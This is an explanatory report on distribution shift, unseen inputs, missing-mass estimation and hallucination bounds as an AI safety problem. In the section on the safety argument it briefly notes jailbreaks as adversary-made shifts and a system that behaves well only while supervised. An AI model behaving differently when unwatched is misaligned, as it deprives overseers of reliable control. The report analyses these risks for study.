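# Distribution shift, small training sets and rare inputs as a safety problem

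## What distribution shift is, and how it differs from rarity

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning system learned from and the data it receives in use. The training distribution gives the probability of each input when developers gather the training data, and the deployment distribution gives the probability of each input when the system is in use. Shift occurs when a speech recogniser trained on recordings made in quiet rooms is used in a noisy car, or when fraudsters change their methods after a fraud detector is trained. Statisticians and machine learning researchers also call it "dataset shift". It matters for safety because a system can pass all its developers' tests and still fail once the inputs change, sometimes without any outward sign.

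A kind of input is a group of inputs that call for the same handling, such as school buses with their stop arms out. A kind can be rare without any distribution shift, if it is equally rare in training and in use. But a small training sample leaves out many rare kinds, and a shift can make one of them common in use.

### Fitting a model to a sample

In the standard setting, developers collect examples that each pair an input with its correct output, such as a photograph with the label "cat". A loss function assigns a number to each prediction, low for a good one and high for a bad one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over the collected examples. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online machine learning textbook, uses the usual terms "empirical risk" for this average and "risk" for the average loss over the whole population from which the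 examples were drawn. Developers want a low risk, but nobody has the whole population, so they minimise the empirical risk and hope that the two are close.

A model could reach a low empirical risk by memorising its examples. To guard against this, developers keep a random part of the data out of training and score the model on it afterwards. Because the split is random, the held-out examples are a fresh draw from the training distribution, and the score is a fair estimate of the risk under that distribution. To apply the score to real use, developers must also assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example, past or future, is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. If this assumption holds, a model with 95% accuracy on a large held-out set will get about 95% of its inputs right in real use.

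If new inputs don't come from the same distribution as the training data, the held-out score is weak evidence of how a model will perform on them. The new inputs may be harder, and many different models can fit the same sample equally well but behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this second problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies had almost equally reliable confidence levels on each of the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one.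 The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test indicated that sample size was an unlikely explanation.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a starker case in speech recognition. They trained an existing speech model further on 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples, among other things. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the six runs had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection, the rates spread over 8.57 points, and a developer who had chosen the run with the best held-out score would have got the worst result. A model with four times the parameters showed the same pattern more mildly, with spreads of 0.06 and 2.66 points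 over three runs.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

P(x, y) is the probability that input x occurs with correct output y. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines distribution shift as any difference between P(x, y) in training and P(x, y) in use. Researchers usually classify shifts by which part of P(x, y) has changed, and this classification predates the field's interest in safety. The first chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela and others, 2009) already treats several types separately, and *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) brought the competing names into one scheme.

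In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x), the probability of each output given the input, stays the same. The textbook chapter's example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do the same with cartoons. The pictures look different, but the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat".

In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y), the distribution of inputs for each output, stays the same. *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on messages that were half spam, then used on an inbox where only 10% are spam. If a phrase is five times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, a training message containing it has a 5/6 probability of being spam, or 83%. In the real inbox the probability is 0.5/1.4, about 36%, so a filter that still relies on the old figure will throw away mail that is probably legitimate.

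In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input calls for a different output. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. A program that classifies product reviews as positive or negative will then misclassify sentences made entirely of familiar words. The textbook chapter gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight while the pictures stay the same. Nobody could discover the change by looking at the pictures. Detectors that only compare new inputs with old ones therefore cannot detect pure concept shift.

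A system can also cause its own shift. The same chapter describes a hypothetical lender whose model has learned that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than those in sneakers. Once the lender acts on this, applicants find out and buy Oxfords, and shoes no longer predict repayment.

Real shifts mix the types. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, describe a model that learned from West Virginia census data to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. To explain such drops they construct a shared population, weighted towards people who are common in both states. Write L(A, B) for the model's average loss on population A when state B's relation between traits and employment applies, with W for West Virginia, M for Maryland and S for the shared population. Then

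L(M, M) − L(W, W) = [L(S, W) − L(W, W)] + [L(S, M) − L(S, W)] + [L(M, M) − L(S, M)].

The first bracket is the drop in performance from having more of the people for whom the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, and reweighting the old data may reduce it. The second is the drop from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, for which developers may need new labels or new variables. The third is the drop from people who are common in Maryland but rare or unseen in West Virginia, and the natural remedy is to survey them.

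### Rare, missed and impossible inputs

"Infrequent or unseen" covers three situations that are easy to confuse. Suppose a driving system learns from 100,000 street scenes drawn at random from one city, where one scene in 10,000 contains a school bus with its stop arm out. The training set will contain about ten of these scenes, so the system has some examples to learn from even though they are rare.

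With a sample of 10,000 scenes, the expected number is one, and the chance of none at all is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. With 1,000 scenes the chance of none is about 90%. If no such scene turns up, the kind is missed: the training distribution contains it and the training set does not. Nothing in the city has changed. A smaller sample turns rare kinds into missed ones and leaves the distribution exactly as it was. (Statisticians call the total probability of all missed kinds the missing mass.)

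Now suppose the developers filmed only during the summer holidays, when no school buses run. Scenes of this kind are then impossible under the training distribution, and a million more summer scenes would not include one. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a coffee-making robot trained only on a clear counter. If there is a vase on the counter when the robot is used, the training data don't show whether breaking it is good, bad or neutral. Other situations don't exist yet at the time of training. For example, no patient records from before the pandemic could include a case of COVID-19.

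The distinction matters when developers prepare a model for a covariate shift by reweighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. This partly works for a rare kind of input. If the training set has ten bus scenes, each can be given two hundred times the weight, but that also magnifies any quirks of those ten scenes. A missed kind has no training examples to reweight. An impossible kind has a training probability of zero, so the ratio would require dividing by zero, and the textbook chapter therefore makes a nonzero training probability a condition of the method. Collecting more data from the same source will eventually produce examples of a missed kind, but examples of an impossible kind have to come from a different source.

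A model that gets a rare kind of input wrong does limited damage as long as the distribution doesn't shift. If the driving system gets every bus scene wrong, it loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, and a fair held-out score already includes that loss on average. But on a school route in the morning, where one scene in fifty has a bus with its arm out, the same fault affects 2% of scenes, two hundred times the old share. The model is unchanged, and every kind of scene on the route also occurs in the city. A shift can therefore be dangerous just by making common a kind of input that the model already gets wrong.

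The mix of inputs a model receives can change within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* tracked alerts from a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35% over the same period, so the rest of the hospital population was probably changing too as the new disease arrived. These figures do not separate true alerts from false ones, so they are evidence of a shift but not of errors.

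For models that learn from a large part of the internet, it is hard to tell inputs the training data happened to miss from inputs the training distribution could not produce, because hardly anyone can check what the data contained. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, starts from the observation that the boundary of their training distribution is ill-defined. Researchers who want a clear case have to build one, as *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) did by training a model from scratch, letter by letter, on machine-written children's stories with practically no spelling mistakes. The model had seen essentially no typos, so inserted typos were out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that the training distribution would never or almost never produce.

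### The safety argument and its exceptions

The term's use in AI safety goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists robustness to distributional shift among five research problems about accidents. In its running example, a cleaning robot could do a lot of harm in an office by using harsh materials that worked well on a factory floor, and if it has never seen a pet, it may try to wash one with soap. This can happen even if the designers gave the robot the right objective, because the cause is "insufficient or poorly curated training data" or a model too simple for the task.

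Amodei and colleagues worry most about silent failure. They note that a speech recogniser trained on clean speech does very badly on noisy speech, yet is often highly confident in its wrong answers, so nothing prompts a person to check. They therefore want a system under shift to perform well often and to recognise when it is performing badly. In their view, most systems come with an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which users can expect good performance only if the training and test distributions are identical.

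Plaut argues that a system presumably did nothing bad in training, or its developers would not have released it. If it does something bad in use, the likely cause is a difference between the two environments. Plaut counts a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, as a shift that an adversary produces on purpose. The end of supervision is also a shift for a system that behaves well only while people supervise it.

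The argument is sound if "did nothing bad in training" means good behaviour on everything the training distribution can produce. But developers only know how the system behaved on the inputs they tried, so they can conclude no more than that the bad case was not among them. The case may be new to the distribution, or the training distribution may have included it without the developers ever testing it.

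Plaut acknowledges this exception and some others. A fault may have been too rare to find before release, testing may have been inadequate, or developers may have found the fault and accepted it. Several systems that are each safe alone may do harm together. Privacy problems are also mostly unrelated to distribution shift.

The exception for rare faults is large for widely used systems. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur with some regularity after public release. They study rare outputs rather than rare inputs. A language model picks each next word at random according to probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can yield harmless answers many times and then a harmful one. The same arithmetic applies to rare inputs. If a fault occurs on average once in ten million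 uses, 100,000 test runs have a 1% chance of revealing it, while 100 million daily uses will produce about ten cases a day, even without distribution shift.

A small training set can thus lead to harm with or without a shift, and a shift makes it worse. But the case for treating small training sets as a safety problem depends on a chain of four steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write of such chains in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step does not automatically support the entire pathway.

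1. Less data leaves more kinds of input unseen. How many more depends on how much of the total probability lies in rare kinds.
2. Models handle unseen inputs worse than seen ones. This is not automatic, since models do sometimes generalise correctly beyond their training data.
3. The resulting errors do harm. A misread cartoon costs nothing, and a misread stop arm can cost a life.
4. Nobody catches the errors in time. A system that recognises an unfamiliar input and hands it to a person can be ignorant and still safe.

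## How the share of unseen inputs grows as the training set shrinks

The first step of the safety argument is that less training data leaves more kinds of input unseen. If a kind of input has probability p under the training distribution, the chance that n independent examples include none of that kind is (1 − p)^n. This chance rises as n falls, and it is very close to e^(−np) when p is small.

Take a kind that makes up one input in 100,000. A training set of 10,000 examples has a 90% chance of lacking it, a set of 100,000 has a 37% chance, and a set of 300,000 has a 5% chance. A developer who wants a 95% chance of at least one example therefore needs about 3/p examples. (The same arithmetic limits what a run of failure-free tests can show about a rare fault.)

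Covering every kind of input with probability p or higher takes more examples than covering one kind chosen in advance, because there can be as many as 1/p such kinds and the training set could miss any of them. The expected number of kinds missed by n examples is at most (1/p)e^(−np), and the developer has to bring this down to 0.05. For kinds as common as one in 10,000, about 122,000 examples are enough, compared with 30,000 for a single such kind. In a related calculation for driving data, *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) adds one hypothetical undiscovered category to the known ones and works out how many recorded scenarios would include them all with a chosen confidence. The number would have to be higher if several categories of the same rarity were still undiscovered.

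### The missing mass

A developer usually cares less about any one absent kind than about the missing mass, the probability that the next input is of some absent kind. To get its expected value, multiply each kind's probability by its chance of being absent, and add up the results:

M(n) = Σ p(1 − p)^n.

A kind adds the most to this sum, about 0.37/n, when its probability is about 1/n. Much more common kinds add less because they almost certainly have an example already, and much rarer kinds, though probably absent, add less because each rarely turns up in use. With k kinds, the expected missing mass therefore cannot exceed k/n. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) proves this bound while deriving results about evaluating generated text. The bound is only useful when there are more examples than kinds.

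Below that point, the unseen share depends on how the probability is spread across kinds. The table compares two invented distributions, each with 50,000 kinds. In one, all kinds are equally likely. In the other, the i-th most common kind has a probability proportional to 1/i, so the hundredth kind is a hundredth as common as the first. This is a form of Zipf's law, which word frequencies in text roughly follow. The figures were calculated for this report from the formula above.

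| Training examples | Missing mass under Zipf's law | Missing mass with equal kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 57% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 50,000 | 17% | 37% |
| 500,000 | 2.4% | 0.005% |

Under Zipf's law, a small training set covers a surprisingly large share of inputs, because a few common kinds make up much of the input and 500 examples include most of them. The unseen share then falls slowly, because the distribution has a long tail of very many kinds that are each rare but together carry much of the probability. Even 50,000 examples, a hundred times as many, leave one input in six unseen. If all kinds are equally likely, a small training set misses far more, but 500,000 examples leave almost nothing unseen.

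The effect of shrinking a training set also depends on its original size. Under Zipf's law, cutting the set from 500,000 examples to 50,000 multiplies the missing mass by seven, while cutting it from 5,000 to 500 raises the missing mass by only about half, because so much was already missing.

The number of kinds absent from the training set is a poor measure of the missing mass. With 50,000 examples, about 75% of the 50,000 Zipf kinds would be absent, but those kinds would make up only 17% of the inputs.

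### Power laws

The Zipf list in the table stops at 50,000 kinds, so enough data will cover it. At five million examples, the missing mass would be one or two in a million. Real inputs may have no such limit, since a stranger street scene is always possible. Suppose the list of kinds is infinite and the i-th kind has probability C × i^(−a), where C is a constant and a is greater than 1 so that the probabilities can add up to one. A rough argument gives the rate at which the missing mass falls.

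1. Kinds with a probability well above 1/n mostly have an example, and kinds well below it mostly don't. The cut-off is at the rank i where C × i^(−a) = 1/n, so i = (Cn)^(1/a).
2. The kinds beyond that rank have a total probability of about C × i^(1−a)/(a − 1).
3. Putting the cut-off rank into this expression gives a missing mass proportional to n^(−(1−1/a)).

To halve the missing mass, a developer has to multiply the data by 2^(a/(a−1)), which is a factor of 4 at a = 2, 8 at a = 1.5, and 64 at a = 1.2. As a gets closer to 1, more of the probability lies in the tail and each new example reduces the missing mass by less.

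*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives the same law, including its constant, in trying to explain why the error of neural networks tends to fall as a power of the amount of data. The learner in Hutter's model memorises every labelled example and is wrong only on kinds it hasn't seen, so its error rate equals the missing mass. Hutter calls this a toy model, and a learner that generalises could do better. But the missing mass doesn't depend on the learner, so Hutter's results for other distributions still apply to it. If probabilities fall exponentially with rank, which is faster than any power law, the missing mass still falls only as 1/n. As long as infinitely many kinds have nonzero probability, there are arbitrarily large training sets for which it is still of the order of 1/n.

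A model may need more than one example of a kind to learn it. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies artificial data generated by a grammar, and assumes that a model learns a grammar rule once the rule's frequency exceeds a constant divided by the number of training examples. The constant depends on the grammar and can be far larger than one. A larger constant raises the share of rules not yet learned at every size of training set, but the share still falls with the same exponent as the set grows. A developer who needs twenty examples of each kind rather than one, say, has a larger share left to learn, and adding data reduces it just as slowly.

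One approach to making self-driving cars safe is to keep finding "triggering events", situations that expose a gap in the design, and to fix each gap before release. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if these events have a heavy-tailed distribution, it may cost too much to find enough of the unknown ones to be confident that the car is safe. This could be true even if the car handles every known hazard well.

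### Estimating the missing mass from the training set

Nobody knows the probabilities of all the kinds in a real training distribution, so developers have to estimate the missing mass from the training set. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to do this during their wartime work on ciphers. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of singletons (kinds that appear exactly once) divided by the number of examples. Using each kind's share of the examples as its probability would always give an estimate of zero, because absent kinds have a share of zero.

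*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains why this works by imagining that each training example is removed in turn. If the removed example's kind doesn't occur among the other n − 1, the example would have been new to a training set of that size. This happens exactly when its kind is a singleton, so the share of examples that would have been new is the number of singletons divided by n. The expected value of this share is Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1), the expected missing mass after n − 1 examples, which is nearly the same as after n. In the Zipf case with 50,000 examples, a developer who knew nothing about the distribution would find about 8,500 singletons and correctly estimate the missing mass at 17%.

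The count of singletons also appears in Vitaly Feldman's theory of memorisation and in a lower bound on how often language models state falsehoods. *Forking* (2026) uses it to study language models trained repeatedly on the same data, estimating how often a familiar context continues in a way the training data never showed. *Forking* also notes that the uncorrected estimate is misleading for tiny samples, since after one draw it is always 100%.

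Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that the mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is at most about 0.62/n when the number of examples, n, is large, whatever the distribution. The typical error is therefore at most about 0.8 percentage points with 10,000 examples and about 5 points with 275. An earlier bound that they quote gives a much weaker guarantee for a single training set, limiting the error only to 79 points at 95% confidence with 10,000 examples. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a computer search to fit an estimator to each sample and reduced the mean squared error to roughly 80% of Good-Turing's, which lowers the typical error by only about a tenth.

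In simulations with 100 kinds, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that Good-Turing closely followed the true missing mass, both when all kinds were equally likely and when their probabilities fell geometrically. Church and Gale ran a much larger test on real text in *Enhanced Good-Turing and Cat.Cal*, using 44 million words of Associated Press news from 1988 and treating each pair of neighbouring words as a kind. They split the data into two halves by assigning pairs alternately to each. The first half had 2,053,146 singletons, so Good-Turing predicts that pairs absent from the first half will occur about that many times in the second. They occurred 2,046,125 times, a difference of 0.3%. The tail was long enough that, after 22 million examples, about 9% of new word pairs were still of unseen kinds.

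The estimate is less useful when the missing mass has to be very small. An error of 0.8 points hardly matters if the true figure is 17%, but it is far too large for a developer who needs the figure to be below 0.01%. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no estimator has a small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample. They constructed pairs of distributions that can produce the same sample even though their missing masses differ in the ratio of seven to five. Good-Turing does achieve a small relative error in large samples when the tail follows a power law, and *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that its convergence there is close to the fastest possible. The estimate is therefore most dependable for long-tailed data, where the missing mass is large.

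All these results also assume independent examples. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, points out that a butterfly collector tends to catch members of the same species together, so days are more plausibly independent than individual butterflies are. Driving video has the same problem. If a camera records one overturned lorry in forty frames, the lorry doesn't count as a singleton, although the car met it only once. Treating frames as independent can therefore give an estimated missing mass near zero for a data set with very few separate events. Counting the kinds that appear on only one drive would be safer.

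### What a system meets in use

The missing mass is a probability for one input, and a system in use receives many. If the distribution doesn't shift and developers don't retrain the model, m uses will include about m × M(n) inputs of kinds absent from the training set. The expected number of different kinds that the system meets for the first time is

Σ (1 − p)^n × [1 − (1 − p)^m],

where the first factor is the chance that training missed the kind and the second is the chance that use doesn't. In the Zipf case with 50,000 training examples, the next 50,000 uses would include about 8,500 inputs of unseen kinds. These would belong to about 7,000 different kinds, so most would turn up only once in that period. Fixing each one after it appears would do little for the next.

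Ecologists know this as the unseen species problem. In the early 1940s Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find on another trip. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* explains how to estimate the expected number from the first sample alone, if the second sample is the same size. The estimate is the number of species seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and the full sum gave an estimate of 75 new species.

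A widely used system, though, receives far more inputs than its training set contains. If it receives r times as many, the method multiplies the number of kinds seen j times in training by r^j. At r = 10, one extra kind seen fifteen times would change the estimate by 10^15. Better methods can predict for larger values of r, but Eriksson describes earlier work showing that, without extra assumptions, prediction is possible only up to about log(n) times the original sample size n. For a million training examples, the natural logarithm is about 14, so the limit is about 14 million uses. A system with 100 million uses a day would pass that within a few hours.

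Beyond that range, a forecaster has to assume something about the tail. If the tail follows a power law, Eriksson's simple estimate is that the number of known kinds grows by a factor of (1 + r)^α, where α is the share of known kinds that are singletons. Suppose a training set has 2,000 kinds, half of them singletons, and the system then receives 99 times as many inputs as it had training examples (r = 99). The number of kinds would grow tenfold, adding 18,000 new ones. If α were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the forecast would be almost 30,000 new kinds, so the forecast is very sensitive to small errors about the tail.

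Distribution shift changes the calculation again. The chance that a kind is absent still depends on its old probability p, but the chance of meeting it now depends on its probability q in use. The expected unseen share becomes

U(n) = Σ q(1 − p)^n.

If one input in a million was of a particular kind when developers gathered 100,000 training examples, there is a 90% chance that they have none of that kind. A system used 10,000 times a day would meet this kind about once every hundred days. If the kind later becomes one input in a thousand, the system will meet it about ten times a day, but the chance that the training set contains an example is still only 10%. To raise that chance to 95%, developers would need about three million examples from the old source, where the kind is still rare, or about 3,000 from the new source.

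A shift can lower the unseen share by making common kinds more common. If no kind becomes more than R times as common, the expected unseen share can grow at most R-fold, but the training set gives no information about R. The Good-Turing estimate depends only on the old examples, so it stays the same even when a shift raises the unseen share. Church and Gale met this problem in their news data. They had to split the text by alternating word pairs, because splitting it into two half-years gave "two quite different samples".

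### Deciding what counts as a kind

Every figure so far depends on how finely we divide inputs into kinds. If each photograph is its own kind, every example is a singleton and the missing mass is 100%. It falls to zero if all street scenes are one kind. Merging two kinds never raises the missing mass, because the merged kind is absent from the training set only if both original kinds are.

Grouping inputs by how they should be handled avoids both extremes, but a model may respond differently to inputs that a person would handle the same way. A doctor would look for the same eye disease in photographs from any camera, yet the retina models of D'Amour and colleagues behaved less consistently on photographs from a camera type that was new to the models. A developer who grouped inputs by disease alone would have counted those photographs as familiar.

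Other fields also have to choose a dividing line. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) describes how biologists sort microbes into "species" by DNA similarity, using a cut-off chosen in advance. Misread sequences then look like new species seen only once, and species seen once (singletons) can make up more than 60% of those in a sample. Labelling mistakes in a training set could inflate the Good-Turing estimate in the same way. Chiu and Chao discard the observed number of singletons and calculate a new one from the numbers of species seen two, three and four times, which errors affect less. In road safety, *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for generating test scenarios, found no objective definition of "known" and "unknown" scenarios. The classification depends on who makes it, since a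 manufacturer and a testing body may each have their own database.

This problem affects how to interpret a recent result. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) propose a measure of how much of a system's input is covered by too little training data. The measure is the total probability of all kinds of input with fewer than τ training examples, where τ is a chosen threshold. At τ = 1 this is the missing mass, and higher thresholds also count kinds with a few examples. (A second version weights each kind by how much harm an error would do.) At τ = 5 they report a blind-spot mass of about 95% for data from wearable motion sensors, and the same figure for 275 hospital admissions. They conclude that poor coverage of rare cases is a general property of machine learning in use.

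In the hospital data, each admission's kind is the first four characters of its main diagnosis code. The blind-spot mass of 0.949 means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a code that occurred fewer than five times, so the other 14 share at most two codes. With only 275 admissions, a diagnosis has to account for nearly 2% of patients for us to expect it five times. The result shows that few diagnoses are that common, which is true of most hospitals. The blind-spot mass would be much lower for a model trained on a million admissions.

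In the wearable data, the share of windows (short recordings) that belong to rare kinds depends heavily on how the kinds are defined. Pal and colleagues had 1,674 windows of 12 activities. If each activity is one kind, less than 2% of the windows belong to a kind with fewer than five examples. Five of the activities have at least 122 windows each, and the others would stay under 2% of the total even if most of them had only four. Pal and colleagues got 95% by dividing the activities much more finely, by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement. Each kind below the threshold has at most four windows, so the division must have produced nearly 400 such kinds or more. A finer or coarser grid would have given a different figure, so the match with the hospital data is weak evidence of a general law.

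A public data set in the same paper shows the effect in smaller steps. Adding tilt and then intensity raised the number of kinds from 14 to 44 to 78, and the blind-spot mass rose each time. The 1,533 five-second windows in this data set came from only two people, and each window shared half its data with the next, so they are much less informative than 1,533 independent examples would be. Two people also cannot represent the range of bodies and gaits among users of a wearable device.

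The paper also presents its measure as a Good-Turing method, but its calculations use each kind's share of the sample as its probability, which gives unseen kinds no weight. At τ = 1 this method would give a missing mass of zero for any data set. It also overstates the probability of rare kinds that did appear. By a formula in Lee and Böhme, a kind with a true probability of one in 100,000 that appears in a sample of 10,000 will have an average share about ten times too high. At τ = 5 the two errors largely cancel. A Good-Turing version would count the admissions whose code occurs five times or fewer, instead of four or fewer, and would give either 95% or 97%. The headline figure still holds after this correction, but it doesn't separate diagnoses that the sample missed from diagnoses with a few examples.

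A large blind-spot mass also doesn't mean that a model will fail. Pal and colleagues express a model's overall accuracy as the exact sum of its accuracy on well-covered kinds of input and its accuracy on the rest, each weighted by how often those kinds occur. Coverage alone doesn't determine either accuracy. If 95% of inputs belong to kinds with fewer than five examples and the model is right 90% of the time overall, it must be right on at least 89% of those inputs.

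## Which unseen inputs a model gets wrong

The second step of the safety argument is that models handle unseen inputs worse than seen ones. How much worse depends on how well the correct output can be inferred from other examples. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) contrast spelling with birthdays. A language model can recognise "Greatings" as a misspelling without having seen that exact mistake, because it can learn how English spelling works from thousands of other words. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model that knows a million people's birthdays still has only about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the next person's.

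Kalai and colleagues call facts like birthdays arbitrary. Many inputs are partly arbitrary. For example, the stop arm on a school bus carries a stop sign, so a driving system trained on ordinary stop signs has some evidence about how to respond. But it can't learn from ordinary stop signs that oncoming cars have to stop too.

A model may fail to learn a pattern even where one exists. When Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, from the same company, writes out its reasoning before answering. It spells the word letter by letter and reliably gets 1. If the two had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the difference comes from the models. A better model can therefore avoid some errors on unseen inputs without any new data, but it can't work out a birthday it was never given.

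### Feldman's model of the long tail

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, worked out what happens when a model can learn little about an input from other examples. Feldman wanted to explain why the best image classifiers fit nearly all their training labels, including wrong ones, even though textbook theory warns against fitting noise.

In Feldman's model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, or kinds of input. The class of bird pictures, for example, includes many species, photographed close up, in foliage or in the sky. Every member of a subpopulation has the same label, and the learner may be unable to predict that label until it has trained on at least one member. The frequencies of the subpopulations have a long tail.

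Suppose a training set of n examples contains only one from some subpopulation (a singleton), and the learner couldn't have predicted its label from the other examples. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all inputs, memorising the label corrects about 1/n of future predictions. If the example is an outlier that will hardly ever recur, memorising it gains almost nothing. The learner can't tell from one example which case applies, so it does best by memorising every singleton.

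The cost of ignoring a singleton is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once:

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and the formula averages these frequencies, weighting each by its chance of producing a singleton. Feldman proved that a learner's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ times the expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong.

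Feldman's numerical example uses the same Zipf distribution as the table in the previous section, with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ is about 0.47/n, so a learner that ignores all the singletons has to guess on about 8% of future inputs (0.47 × 17%). With ten equally common classes, one guess in ten is right, so ignoring the singletons adds about 7 percentage points of error. No learner can avoid a further error of about 15%, which is the missing mass of 17% minus the correct guesses. With two classes, more guesses are right, so the added error falls to 4 points and the unavoidable error to 8.5%. With ten classes but only 5,000 examples, the missing mass is 37% and the unavoidable error about 33%.

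Developers sometimes knowingly accept the errors that come from ignoring singletons. Differential privacy, for example, refers to training methods that limit the influence of any one example, so that nobody can find out from the model whether a particular person's record was in the data. Feldman cites experiments in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on another standard set of digit images. The additional errors fell on unusual examples, and accuracy dropped most for groups with little data. Under Feldman's theory, any technique that limits memorisation should produce the same pattern, including compressing a model to reduce the compute it needs, so a compressed model could fail on rare kinds of input that were in its training set.

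In later work that Feldman summarises, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found many single training images in standard image collections that matter for particular test images. Removing one of them sharply reduced the model's accuracy on a similar-looking test image, with no significant effect on the rest of the test set. So one example can decide how a real classifier handles a rare kind of input.

However, the 15% figure is based on the assumption that labels of unseen kinds are completely unpredictable. A classifier that has learned features such as beaks and wings will often recognise an unfamiliar species as a bird, so its error will be lower than Feldman's example suggests.

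### The singleton floor for language models

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, the share of singletons in the training data puts a lower bound on how often a model hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their result applies to base models, which have been trained only to imitate a large body of text. The proof compares producing true statements with the easier task of recognising them.

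1. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Set a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random.
2. Use the language model as a judge. The judge accepts a statement if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors.
3. Suppose the judge accepts some share of the errors. The model generates each of these with a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least that share of its output.
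4. Suppose the judge rejects some share of the valid statements. The training distribution then gives that much probability to statements below the threshold. A calibrated model gives the same total to statements below the threshold, but no valid statement there can take more than 1/|E|. If valid statements are far fewer than errors, nearly all of this probability has to go to errors.
5. Each of the two shares concerns half the test, so their sum is twice the judge's overall rate of mistakes.

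The result is

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's rate of mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to them.

The judge cannot avoid mistakes on arbitrary facts. If the training data never mention a person's birthday, it has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The probability of meeting such a person is called the missing mass. By the Good-Turing estimate, it is about equal to the share of singletons, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may remember every birthday it saw once and still make these errors, because they are about people it never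 read about.

The exact theorem subtracts some further terms. With N training examples and a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ (share of singletons) − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is large unless N is very large. If the model is perfectly calibrated and 20% of its training examples are singletons, the guaranteed floor is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated learner can keep its error rate close to the share of singletons, so for large N the floor can't be much higher.

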